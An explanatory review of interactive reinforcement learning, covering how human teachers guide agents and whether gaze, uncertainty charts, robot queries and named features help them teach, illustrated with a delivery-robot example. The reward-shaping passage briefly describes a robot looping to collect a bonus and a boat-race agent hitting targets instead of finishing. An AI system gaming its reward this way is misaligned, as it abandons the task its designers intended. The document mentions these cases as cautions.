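# Explanations that help people understand and steer reinforcement-learning agents during training

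## Teaching a reinforcement-learning agent, and why the teacher needs to see its policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Usually a designer writes the rule that awards the reward and then leaves the agent to practise. In interactive training, a person called the teacher also influences the agent repeatedly while it learns. Any input the teacher gives to influence the learning is called guidance. The teacher can judge what the agent does, show it what to do, or suggest or forbid actions.

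To guide well, a teacher has to know what the agent has learned so far and how the last piece of guidance affected it. Both are hard to see because the agent stores what it has learned as numbers, often the many parameters of a neural network. Researchers have therefore proposed giving teachers explanations, meaning information about why the agent acts as it does, what it has learned, or what guidance changed.

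### Policies and Q-values

A state is the situation in which the agent has to decide, such as a robot's position in a building or the picture on the screen of a video game. An action is one of the things the agent can do in that state. After each action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Many policies give every action a probability instead of selecting a single one. The policy changes throughout training, and the current policy is the one the agent has at a given moment.

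The reward for one step says little about whether the step was wise, since a pleasant step can lead into a dead end. Many methods therefore estimate a Q-value: the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy afterwards. (Distant rewards usually count for somewhat less than immediate ones.) Averaging the Q-values in a state, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action, gives the value of the state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define one more quantity, the advantage:

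advantage of an action = its Q-value − the value of the state

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the agent does on average in that state.

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction has Q-values of 5.0 for the short corridor, 4.6 for the long corridor and 1.0 for the stairs. If it always picks the option with the highest Q-value, it takes the short corridor. The teacher wants it to take the long one, for reasons that the reward doesn't include. The long corridor's Q-value is only 0.4 lower, but nobody could tell that from watching the robot, because it would make the same turn if that value were 0.5.

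Watching can also mislead, because a learning agent does not always take the action it currently rates best. It has to try other actions to find out what they are worth, which is called exploration. One common method picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where a higher τ, the temperature, makes the choices more random. With τ at 1, the robot takes the short corridor about 59 percent of the time, the long corridor 40 percent and the stairs 1 percent. A teacher who watches two deliveries has roughly a one-in-six chance of seeing the robot take the long corridor both times, and might well then conclude that it has learned the lesson.

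### How guidance enters learning

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by which part of the learner guidance changes: the reward function, the policy, the exploration, or the estimates of future reward. The same button press from a teacher may have quite different effects depending on which part it changes.

The simplest way for a teacher to guide an agent is to watch it and mark its actions as good or bad. Some learners add up these marks as if they were reward. TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone, instead fits a model that predicts how the teacher would judge each action, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted judgement. A third method, Advise, treats each mark as a label for a right or wrong action. It also allows for a teacher who is sometimes mistaken, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement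 Learning Tasks* (2019) describes. If the teacher judges correctly 80 percent of the time, and has approved the long corridor twice and never disapproved of it, the probability that taking it is a good action is 94 percent. With all these methods, marks arrive late, and a mark may refer to the last move or to everything the agent did in the past minute.

Teachers don't have to react as quickly when they give feedback as preferences. A rollout is a run of a policy in the environment, shown or recorded from start to finish. The teacher compares two rollouts, or short clips from them, and picks the better one. The learner then adjusts a learned model of the reward until the preferred clip gets the higher total. The policy changes only later, when the agent has trained on the new reward. Zhang and colleagues report that teachers in one such system had to judge as little as 1 percent of the agent's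 actions, but note that watching two clips for every choice takes time and effort.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task. The agent can copy the teacher's action in each recorded state, which changes the policy directly, or it can infer a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are best and then train on that. When the agent copies the teacher, small errors carry it into states that the teacher never showed it, where it makes larger errors. A method called DAgger deals with this by collecting demonstrations in the states that the agent reaches, so even the choice of what to demonstrate depends on the current policy.

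With action advice, the teacher names an action for a particular state, such as "take the long corridor here." Some learners shift their policy towards the advised action, and others only try it more often while exploring. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that both uses assume the teacher knows a nearly optimal way to do the task.

Reward shaping adds a term F, derived from guidance, to the original reward R, and the agent learns to maximise R + F. A single bonus of 1 for entering the long corridor would raise that corridor's Q-value from 4.6 to 5.6, above the short corridor's. But if the robot can loop back to the junction and collect the bonus again, it may get more reward from going round in circles than from delivering parcels, and so learn to neglect its job. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite a similar accident with a badly designed reward, in which an agent steering a boat in a race kept hitting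 targets along the course for points and never headed for the finish.

A bias makes some actions more likely without excluding the others. An action restriction prevents the agent from choosing certain actions in some states. Both directly change what the agent tries, but they affect what it learns only through the experience that follows. A robot barred from the short corridor will take the long one, but it may keep its Q-value of 5.0 for the short one.

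### Praise and punishment depend on what the learner did before

TAMER and Advise share the assumption that a teacher's judgements depend on the action and on what the teacher is trying to teach, but not on the learner's current policy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The instructions told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided the green but made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step,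 the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero.

The dog could not learn, because the researchers had programmed all three of its walks. On the first two it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the condition. On the third it always made the detour. Everybody therefore saw the same first step from the same square on the third walk, and the only difference was how the dog had behaved on the first two walks.

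| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean judgement of the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been trampling the green, and to punish it if the dog had done as well or better earlier. Judgements in the bad condition differed from those in both the alright and good conditions (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other.

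This is good but narrow evidence that the learner's past behaviour can flip the sign of a judgement. It covers one step of one small task, and the paper does not give the number of participants. The average for the bad dog is so far below the median that some people must have punished it even though it improved. The figures also do not quite fit the idea that people simply score change, because the alright dog neither improved nor got worse, yet it received the harshest average of all. Participants probably judged the dog against the ideal path as well as against its record.

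MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless propose the advantage as a good model of what such judgements mean, and they built a learning algorithm, COACH, on it. Suppose that the robot at the junction behaves well everywhere else and never comes back to the junction, and that its teacher goes by its Q-values. If the robot nearly always takes the stairs, the value of the junction is about 1.0 and the advantage of the long corridor is 3.6, so the teacher praises the robot warmly for taking the long corridor. If it nearly always takes the short corridor, the value is about 5.0 and the advantage of the long corridor is −0.4, so the teacher mildly reproaches it for the same choice. Similarly, a teacher who ranks the long corridor first would praise a robot for taking the short one if it used to take the stairs, but criticise it if it had already learned to take the long corridor. Once the robot takes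 an action every time, the advantage of that action falls to zero. This would explain why teachers give less and less feedback as training goes on, although, as MacGlashan and colleagues concede, the teachers may just be tired.

To give exactly this kind of feedback, the teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, the teacher estimates the policy from the robot's actions, and a wrong estimate leads to wrong guidance. A teacher who happens to see the robot take the long corridor twice may think it has learned to prefer that route. The teacher may then stop praising that choice, or scold the robot for returning to its old habit, even though its policy has not changed.

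The dog experiment does not test this last step, because the researchers told participants how good the dog was and the dog then behaved accordingly. It is therefore an inference, though a small one, that people with a wrong picture of the policy give wrong guidance. MacGlashan and colleagues left it to future work to study how people model an agent's policy and how much their model differs from the actual policy.

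Even a correct picture of the policy may not be enough, because the teacher can be wrong about how the learner uses guidance. In another part of the same paper, the researchers used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stand still whenever a ball was in view and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded standing still with many rapid button presses, then taught the robot to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects together, it correctly stood still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single press as new evidence of how good standing still was. Because one press was weaker evidence than the earlier burst, the estimate for standing still fell below the one for driving forward. The researchers designed this case to expose a weakness in TAMER, a rival to their own algorithm, so it may not be typical.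 Still, a teacher in that position would see praise undo the lesson and could not tell why.

### What a teacher may need explained

An early programme to explain the learning process came from Ann Nowé's group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). VUB AI Lab's *Explainable AI*, the outline of a four-year research position, aims to explain to the user what has been learned, how the learning progressed, and "how the knowledge was applied". VUB AI Lab's *Towards Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives the same aims for a project that ran from 2019 to 2022. According to the outline, people had until then usually gained insight into a learned policy by watching a typical run or analysing the rewards.

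The last of the three aims is broader than teaching, covering whether a policy goes as planned when the agent carries it out and whether the expected reward is at risk. But in interactive training, part of the agent's knowledge comes from the teacher, who will want to know how the agent used it. At the junction, an account of what the robot has learned would show the gap of 0.4 between the corridors. An account of its progress would show whether that gap is closing or has been stuck for days. An account of how it used guidance would show whether yesterday's advice moved the Q-value, only changed which way the robot turned, or had no effect.

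The Brussels outline lists guiding the policy as a separate objective. Reward shaping and demonstrations are generally used to speed up learning towards the best policy, but the group asked whether an agent might give up a limited amount of optimality so that its behaviour matches the user's intuition, preference or unspoken knowledge. In the junction example, the robot's estimated value for doing what the teacher wants is 0.4 lower than for its best option. A teacher who could see that figure could decide whether to accept the loss.

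In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and position paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) consider explanation across an agent's whole life, which they divide into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. In the learning phase, a domain expert, who knows the task but not necessarily machine learning, gives feedback and may bias the agent's choices or disallow some of them. They argue that explanations in this phase should show the expert how the current policy works, how learning is progressing and what effect the guidance has had. The explanations should also come quickly enough not to interrupt the teaching, and be in the expert's own language.

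They also found many methods that let a human act as teacher, but few explanations designed to help one. Most explanation techniques came from work on neural networks in general. A heatmap, for instance, marks the parts of a camera image that mattered to the network, but it covers a single state and leaves out the other actions and their expected rewards, so the teacher still cannot tell why the robot turned left. Retzlaff and colleagues also describe a more basic problem, which they take from earlier work by Glanois and others. Explanations of a network are unreliable during training, which is when teachers do their work, because the network may not yet behave coherently enough to have anything to explain.

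Another objection is that an explanation could pass the checks Retzlaff and colleagues recommend for the learning phase without helping people teach the agent better. They recommend checking that the explanation is true to the model, asking users in a survey whether it is relevant to the task, and timing how many milliseconds it takes to produce.

### Understanding, satisfaction and teaching outcome

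A teacher understands the policy to the extent that their beliefs about it are accurate. Satisfaction is the teacher's opinion of the explanation or of the experience of teaching with it. The teaching outcome is the measured quality of the resulting agent.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) presents the hypothesis that good, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model of the system, which then lets them perform well and trust the system to the right degree. It sets out ways to measure each stage separately so that this hypothesis can be tested.

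Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that studies with human participants commonly rely on self-reports, such as how confident people feel or how well they think they understand. To measure understanding itself, they suggest asking people to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what change in the situation would make it act differently. For example, researchers could ask a teacher which way the robot will turn at the junction. Gyevnar and Towers admit that a participant may guess the next action easily and still know little about the agent's longer plans. Their proposals concern people who look for faults in an agent or work alongside one, so a test for teachers must also measure what happens to the agent afterwards.

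A test of understanding can't replace that either. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski (2025) cites work on human-AI teams which concluded that neither subjective ratings nor tests of people's mental models predict well how much explanations help the team. Working with an agent is different from teaching it, but the same reasons apply. A teacher may understand that the robot undervalues the long corridor but have no way to give guidance that would raise its estimate. Another may understand very little and still do better because the explanation happened to point to the one state where a correction was needed.

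Some recent studies are designed to measure what the robot learns separately from how people experience teaching it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answer a robot's questions about how it should handle a coffee mug near a laptop. The researchers score the reward function that the robot recovers from the answers, and separately ask participants whether the questions were easy, whether their purpose was clear, and whether they felt able to express what the robot needed to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has people teach a robot arm by demonstration after they see a rollout, read an explanation of what the robot is missing, or get neither, and tests whether the explanation leads to a better learned reward. The researchers make this comparison because, they argue, a rollout lets the teacher see a failure but leaves them to work out its cause.

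*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares two tools for teaching an agent through preferences. Participants spent 21 minutes with a tool for comparing whole groups of behaviours and 21 minutes with a conventional one that showed behaviours in pairs. They rated the group tool as more efficient and more useful. It also produced policies with a higher average reward (1043 against 648), though in three of the ten sessions its policy was not the better one.

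## What the learner signals about its intentions, uncertainty and progress

A teacher has to watch the agent anyway, so the simplest explanations are signals the agent gives while it acts. It can look at the object it is about to use, display how unsure it is or how well it is doing, or ask about something it has not yet learned. These signals reveal little of the policy but may be enough to show a teacher where to help next.

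### Looking before acting

*Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's 2006 doctoral thesis at MIT, used a computer game to study how ordinary people teach a reinforcement-learning agent. In the game, Sophie's Kitchen, an agent stands between a shelf, a table and an oven and has to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The agent learns Q-values. It receives a reward of −0.04 for every step and −1 for a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, which also ends the attempt. The player can add a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down.

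In a first experiment, 18 players could teach the agent only with this reward. They could attach it to an object, and the instructions presented it as feedback on what the agent had done. Even so, 15 of them rewarded the empty bowl or empty tray while it was still on the shelf. The agent had not yet done anything useful with it, so these players must have meant "pick this up next". The agent instead credited the reward to the action it had just taken.

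The players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz suggests that people gave more once they noticed their rewards were having an effect. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the opposite trend, a decline in feedback, to policy-dependent feedback.

Thomaz then gave players a separate way to direct the agent. Right-clicking an object restricts the agent's next action to a random choice among those that involve the object. With this option, the agent learned the task in fewer actions and attempts, and it failed less often during training.

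To use the option well, a player has to know when the agent needs direction, so Thomaz made the agent look at objects before acting. In each state, the agent finds the actions whose Q-values are within a fixed bound of the highest and looks at each action's object for one second. It glances at one object and acts if one action is clearly best, but may look around for five seconds if five are nearly equal, which gives the player time to click.

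Suppose the delivery robot at the junction followed this rule with a bound of 0.5. It would look down the short corridor (5.0) and the long one (4.6), but not at the stairs (1.0), and then turn into the short corridor. The teacher would see that the robot rated the two corridors almost equally, which they couldn't tell from the turn alone. But the Q-values may be close either because the agent has learned nothing yet or because the options really are about equally good, as when a recipe works whether the flour or the eggs go in first. The agent looks around in the same way in both cases, but it needs help only in the first.

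More than 75 people played the new version online. Thomaz compared players whose agent looked at objects with players whose agent waited for the same time at every step. Both groups could guide the agent. For each piece of guidance, she counted how many actions were nearly tied at that moment, up to five. She classed the agent's uncertainty as high if there were three or more and low if there were three or fewer, so exactly three counted as both. Players whose agent looked at objects gave 48 percent of their guidance at high uncertainty, compared with 36 percent in the other group (p = 0.027, one-tailed), and 79 percent at low uncertainty, compared with 85 percent (p = 0.015, one-tailed).

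These shares add up to more than 100 percent because a three-way tie counts as both high and low. Simple arithmetic separates them:

| Nearly tied actions when the player gave guidance | Agent waits | Agent looks at objects |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Players shifted their guidance towards moments when the agent had more options open, although more than half of it still came when there were only one or two. Some of the shift may be due to timing rather than information. The agent took another second to look at each additional object, so players had more time to click when more actions were tied.

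The percentages describe when people gave guidance, but not how much they gave or whether it helped. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) cites a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, which found that gaze reduced redundant guidance but did not improve the agent's learning any further. The teacher does less work for the same result, which is a smaller benefit than the claim in Thomaz's abstract that better instruction in turn improves learning.

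Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a robot with more than 20 motors in its face. Leonardo perked up its ears when somebody spoke, looked at the object a person pointed to, and glanced at the teacher more often when it was unsure of a task. Thomaz first tried to have the face show the robot's overall state continuously, but both the state and the expression were nearly always average. Expressions that lasted two or three seconds and marked particular events worked better. Leonardo looked surprised when it started to learn a new task, looked focused when it practised one, and looked happy when an attempt succeeded or sad when it failed.

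In an experiment with Leonardo, people taught the robot the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. The robot either showed such cues throughout or revealed its state only when somebody asked. Thomaz reports that the cues significantly improved the teaching session. But the errors in this task arose when the robot failed to recognise speech or pointing. The cues helped people notice whether an instruction had been received, which is easier than working out what the robot had learned from it.

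### One chart for uncertainty, another for performance

Li and colleagues replaced gestures with numbers on a screen, and measured how people taught and how good the agent became. Their agent used TAMER to learn Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears a row by filling it.

Let Ĥ(s, a) be TAMER's estimate of how the teacher would judge action a in state s. In the Tetris game, an action was the final position of a piece, and the agent represented the board with 46 features, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Pressing one key counted as +1 and pressing another as −1, and teachers could press several times for emphasis. If r is the total for a placement, TAMER adjusts its estimate to reduce the error |r − Ĥ(s, a)|. It ignores future rewards, on the assumption that a teacher who approves of a placement has already thought about its consequences. If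 the teacher pressed no key, this version left the estimate unchanged.

For the uncertainty display, Li and colleagues measured how different the current board was from boards on which the teacher had already given feedback:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances, computed over the 46 features, to the three most similar boards with feedback. A chart above the game showed U as a pink bar for the piece about to land and dark blue bars for earlier pieces. Its axis was labeled only "high" and "low". The performance display looked similar, but each bar showed the number of lines the agent had cleared in a whole game. The learning algorithm used neither number, so a display could affect the agent only through the teacher.

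The researchers recruited 70 people from more than ten countries and randomly divided them into three groups, one of which saw no chart. They excluded 19 who never started or who used the wrong identity when they came back, which left 51. Participants trained their agent over the internet, as often as they liked, for seven days. Each trained agent then played 20 games without a teacher.

| | No chart | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
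|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Training time, relative to no chart | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pieces placed in training, relative to no chart | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Key presses, relative to no chart | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

Both charts led people to give significantly more feedback. The performance chart also clearly made them train for longer, while the evidence for the uncertainty chart was borderline (p = 0.05 for time and 0.076 for pieces). Compared with people without a chart, those who saw the uncertainty chart pressed the keys almost four times as often, but their agents cleared 30 percent fewer lines. Agents from the performance group cleared 34 percent more.

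Li and colleagues conclude that the performance chart improved the agents and the uncertainty chart made them worse. The averages fit this conclusion throughout training, but neither group's final difference from the group without a chart is statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart). These are one-tailed tests, which reach significance more easily than two-tailed ones, and the researchers had predicted that the uncertainty chart would help. Teachers' results must also have varied widely for a gap of 300 lines to be so uncertain. The study is good evidence that a chart can get people to give far more feedback without any sign of a better agent, but only weak evidence that the uncertainty chart made agents worse.

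### Do teachers optimise what they see?

Li and colleagues suggest that the management saying "you get what you measure" explains their results. In their account, people who saw the number of cleared lines tried to raise it, and people who saw the uncertainty bar tried to lower it, even when this did not improve the agent's play.

The formula for U makes this possible. Suppose the three most similar boards with feedback are at distances of 10, 20 and 40. The bar is then at 0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 17.5. When the teacher presses a key, the current board joins the boards with feedback, so the three smallest distances become 0, 10 and 20. The bar falls to 0.55 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 6. It falls just as far if the teacher presses the wrong key, because U measures how much of the game the feedback has covered, not whether the feedback was right.

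Li and colleagues first checked whether people behaved this way by looking at where they gave feedback. The uncertainty group gave it on a much wider range of boards, including many with a stack that was high in the middle and low at the sides. The difference appeared after about 300 pieces, while the agents were still improving. Within this group, teachers who concentrated their feedback on fewer kinds of board trained better agents. These results fit the explanation, but a conscientious teacher might have spread feedback just as widely, since the chart was meant to draw attention to unfamiliar boards.

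To simulate a distracted teacher, the researchers then took the training records of the group without a chart and, wherever a teacher had given no feedback, added a random reward or punishment with probability ε. TAMER then learned from the altered records. They repeated this ten times for every teacher and tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5. As ε rose, the agents' uncertainty and scores both fell. At ε = 0.25, the average uncertainty and final score were close to those of the real uncertainty group.

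One adjustable number reproduced two separate results, which gives the explanation some support. After the first 400 pieces, however, the real group's uncertainty was lower than the simulation predicted, and ε = 0.5 fitted better. Li and colleagues infer that teachers became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. That may be true, but they added this assumption after seeing the data. The simulation shows that careless key presses at this rate would be enough to explain the loss, but not whether people made them.

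Going by the averages in the table, the uncertainty group pressed roughly 1.4 times as often per piece as people without a chart, and the performance group roughly 0.3 times as often. The performance group therefore left the agent alone most of the time, as one would expect of people who press a key only when they have something to correct. Their lower rate could also be a result of having better agents, because a good agent survives longer and needs less correction. Longer training is less likely to explain why the performance group's agents were better, because nearly all the improvement came within the first 600 pieces.

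Among teachers who saw the uncertainty chart, those who rated themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps they pressed keys because they wanted to reduce the agent's uncertainty. But the researchers calculated 24 correlations, and some of those would look strong by chance.

Agents can perform worse with more feedback even when their teachers see no chart. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues), the first report on the Tetris study, describes an earlier experiment with an agent that deliberately chose worse actions whenever feedback became sparse. Its teachers gave feedback more often than teachers of ordinary TAMER agents, but the agent performed worse. These teachers had no number to optimise, so something else must explain the result, perhaps the bad moves themselves.

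"You get what you measure" is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the Tetris study's result. Confirming it would take an experiment that varied the measure, for instance by comparing the original bar with one that falls only when the agent gets better at predicting the teacher's judgements. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a crude measure because they expected it to draw the most feedback, and it did. Their result is thus a reason to avoid this particular measure, but it is weaker evidence about whether teachers should see uncertainty at all.

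### Questions in gestures

A tall bar shows that the agent is unsure, but not what it is unsure about. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask the teacher about, so each query also shows the teacher what the learner doesn't yet know. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried this in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010) with Simon, a humanoid robot with an expressive head. This was not reinforcement learning, because Simon learned no policy, only how to classify arrangements of paper shapes. But as in reinforcement learning, the teachers could not see what the robot had understood.

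Simon had 24 paper shapes in front of it, which differed in colour, shape and size. The teacher placed one above another and told Simon whether the pair was, for example, a "snowman", meaning a small circle above a large one. Simon kept track of every rule that fit the examples so far. Chao and colleagues illustrate this with single shapes. If the teacher wants to teach "red" and begins with a small red circle, seven rules are possible: red, small, circle, and every combination of these. A small green circle, given as a counterexample, rules out the three that do not mention red. For its next query, Simon looked for an example that split the remaining rules as evenly as possible, so that either answer would eliminate about half of them.

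The robot Simon had to ask questions without words. It pointed to the upper or lower position, looked at one of six groups of shapes on the table, and lit up its ears in the colour it was asking about. To ask "Can we put the small red circle here?", it pointed to the lower position, looked at the small circles and turned its ears red. When the teacher tested it, Simon nodded, shook its head or shrugged. The researchers told participants that the robot might try to communicate, but not how.

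Nine people took part in this pilot study, seven with the queries and two without. Five of the seven did not understand the queries. They could tell that Simon needed more examples but not which ones, and some misread the gestures, for example by taking red ears to mean anger.

The five people who misunderstood the queries took 32 minutes on average to teach Simon four concepts, and the robot's accuracy afterwards was 71 percent. The two who understood the queries needed 20 minutes and reached 94 percent. The two who saw no queries needed 25 minutes. Chao and colleagues give the accuracy for this last pair as 80 percent in one place and 71 percent in another, but on either figure the pair taught more efficiently than the five who misunderstood. They worked through the possibilities systematically without the robot's help, and only 16 percent of their examples taught Simon nothing new, compared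 with 30 percent for the five. Chao and colleagues suspect that the five stopped keeping track of their examples because the robot seemed to be doing it for them.

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the researchers formed the groups only after seeing who had understood. The two people who worked out what the gestures meant may have been better teachers anyway. The evidence that the gestures failed is more convincing than the evidence that the queries worked, because most people who saw the gestures did not understand them.

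Teachers may not welcome a query even when they understand it. One of the two teachers who understood the queries followed all of them and taught the robot, Simon, every concept perfectly, though he sometimes added an example of his own just in case. The other thought Simon's choice of questions was inefficient and felt like disobeying. But the people who saw no queries wished the robot could ask some.

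### Naming what earlier teaching left out

Two studies from 2026 by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu at MIT put the robot's query into words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, a robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of four features, and has to find the weights w:

reward = w₁ × distance from the laptop + w₂ × distance from people + w₃ × uprightness of the mug + w₄ × closeness to the table

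Suppose the teacher always keeps the mug upright but passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the teacher was too busy with the mug to think about it. The researchers call the laptop feature underspecified.

Their method finds features the teacher neglected by looking at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A neglected feature should vary more than one the teacher controls. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do or don't care about each feature and compare the teacher's variation with theirs. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The method then selects the set of features the teacher most probably neglected, and the robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

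Twelve people tested the wording of this request by guiding a real robot arm by hand. Each taught the robot after a request without comment, after a rollout, and after an explanation that named the feature, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop." Everybody knew all four goals and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and from the laptop in the other. The researchers told the robot which feature to name, so the explanation was always right.

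The researchers scored the learned reward by the quality of the movements it selected, on a scale from 0 for the worst available movement to 1 for the best. The score rose by 0.021 after an explanation, but fell by 0.018 after a request without comment and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation differed significantly from each of the other conditions (p < 0.001), although a gain of two percent of the scale is small. Seeing the robot's mistake in a rollout before correcting it was no better than seeing nothing, at least when people saw a single rollout that nobody had chosen to be informative.

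At least part of the gain came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations, not from better teaching. In the explanation condition, the learner relied on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and on the old ones for everything else. In the other conditions, it weighted all demonstrations alike because it had no information about what the teacher had focused on. When the researchers removed the special weighting, the explanation condition's gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. The differences between the three conditions were no longer significant when all of them used the weighting.

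The explanation was still useful, because it gave the learner good reason to assume the teacher was attending to the named feature. Participants overwhelmingly reported that they had emphasised this feature, whereas after a rollout they often picked the wrong one. Their movements also showed less careful control of the other features once the robot had named one.

Even when a robot names a feature, people may differ on what to do about it. When the robot named the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away from it as possible, and others moved closer to show a safe working distance. The researchers suggest that future robots show the intended behaviour along with the name.

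The explanation did not significantly reduce the workload of teaching, which participants rated at 26 out of 100 with the explanation and 28 with either the rollout or no comment. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no comment. Some who preferred the rollout found it easier to correct a movement they could see than to respond to a description.

*Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, reduces the teacher's work to choosing between two movements. To decide what to ask, the robot needs a starting estimate of each feature's weight and how certain that weight is. The usual method takes this estimate straight from the demonstrations, so the robot may start confident and wrong about a feature that the teacher neglected. The informed version keeps what the demonstrations taught about well-covered features, assumes that irrelevant features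 have weights near zero, and treats the weights of neglected features as unknown. The robot picks the question it expects to learn most from, so it then mostly asks about the neglected features.

The study tested both kinds of starting estimate with and without an explanation, giving four conditions. Twelve people completed all four, answering ten questions in each of two tasks per condition. The explanation named the neglected feature and asked participants to focus on it. A simulated demonstrator had supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers again gave the robot the correct feature.

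Both the informed estimate and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped by a similar amount on its own, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The explanation also made questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and lowered the rated workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. The informed estimate had no significant effect on any of these ratings, so a study that measured only people's experience would have missed its benefit.

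As in the May study, the explanation affects the learner as well as the teacher. When the robot has named a feature, the method selects pairs of movements that differ in that feature and interprets each answer as if the teacher had considered only that feature. The measured benefit of the explanation includes the effect of these changes, which the experiment does not separate from the explanation's effect on people's answers.

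Simulations in the same paper also show that an explanation can become harmful if the robot keeps repeating it. With a single neglected feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse. The method limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Suppose the right weights are 0.8 for keeping the mug upright and 0.6 for avoiding the laptop. If the teacher answers only with the laptop in mind, the robot gets no evidence about how to balance the two. Its weight for the laptop may rise to 0.9, which leaves at most 0.44 for keeping the mug upright. One participant noticed the same problem and was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The researchers propose that the robot should widen the teacher's attention again as it learns, but they have not worked out when.

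### Why a name may work where a bar did not

The uncertainty bar in Tetris and the request about the laptop both show what the learner has yet to learn, but teachers can lower the bar by pressing any key, even if they teach the learner nothing. To respond to the request, a teacher has to move the mug past the laptop at some distance, and the robot can learn from that distance. The robot also didn't display a score that people could improve by giving more demonstrations.

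A signal that names something specific also leaves less for the teacher to work out. A tall bar in Tetris meant that the board was unfamiliar in some combination of 46 features, but the teacher could not tell which. A name also tells the learner which part of the teacher's response to rely on. TAMER lacked this information and gave a half-hearted key press the same weight as a considered one. A name helps only if the teacher understands it, however. Simon's gestures also referred to something specific, but most people could not decipher them.

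Nobody has compared a bar with a named feature on the same task, and the studies differ in almost everything else, including the kind of guidance and the learner. The 2026 robots could name a feature because their designers gave them a short list of features with ordinary names. An agent that learns from raw images may not have features like these to name.

The robots in both user studies also never named the wrong feature. In the October simulations, however, the method sometimes identified a well-taught feature as neglected. The learner then discarded what it had learned about that feature and started from a worse reward. Such an error could do more damage with a human teacher, because participants in the May study took less care over everything the robot had not named.

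## Choosing which behaviour and decisions to show the teacher

The rollout that people saw in the coffee-mug experiment didn't help them teach, but nobody had chosen it to be informative. An agent may complete thousands of rollouts between two pieces of guidance, and a teacher has time to watch only a few, so it matters which ones the system shows.

### Clips of important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed summarising an agent's behaviour in a few short clips, much as sports scouts do with a player's games. Their method, also called HIGHLIGHTS, picks states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot of future reward. It defines the importance of a state as a gap between two Q-values:

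importance of a state = its highest Q-value − its lowest Q-value

At the delivery robot's junction, the short corridor has a Q-value of 5.0 and the stairs have 1.0, so the importance is 4.0. Halfway down a corridor, where the robot can only drive on or pause, the values might be 5.0 and 4.9, which gives an importance of 0.1.

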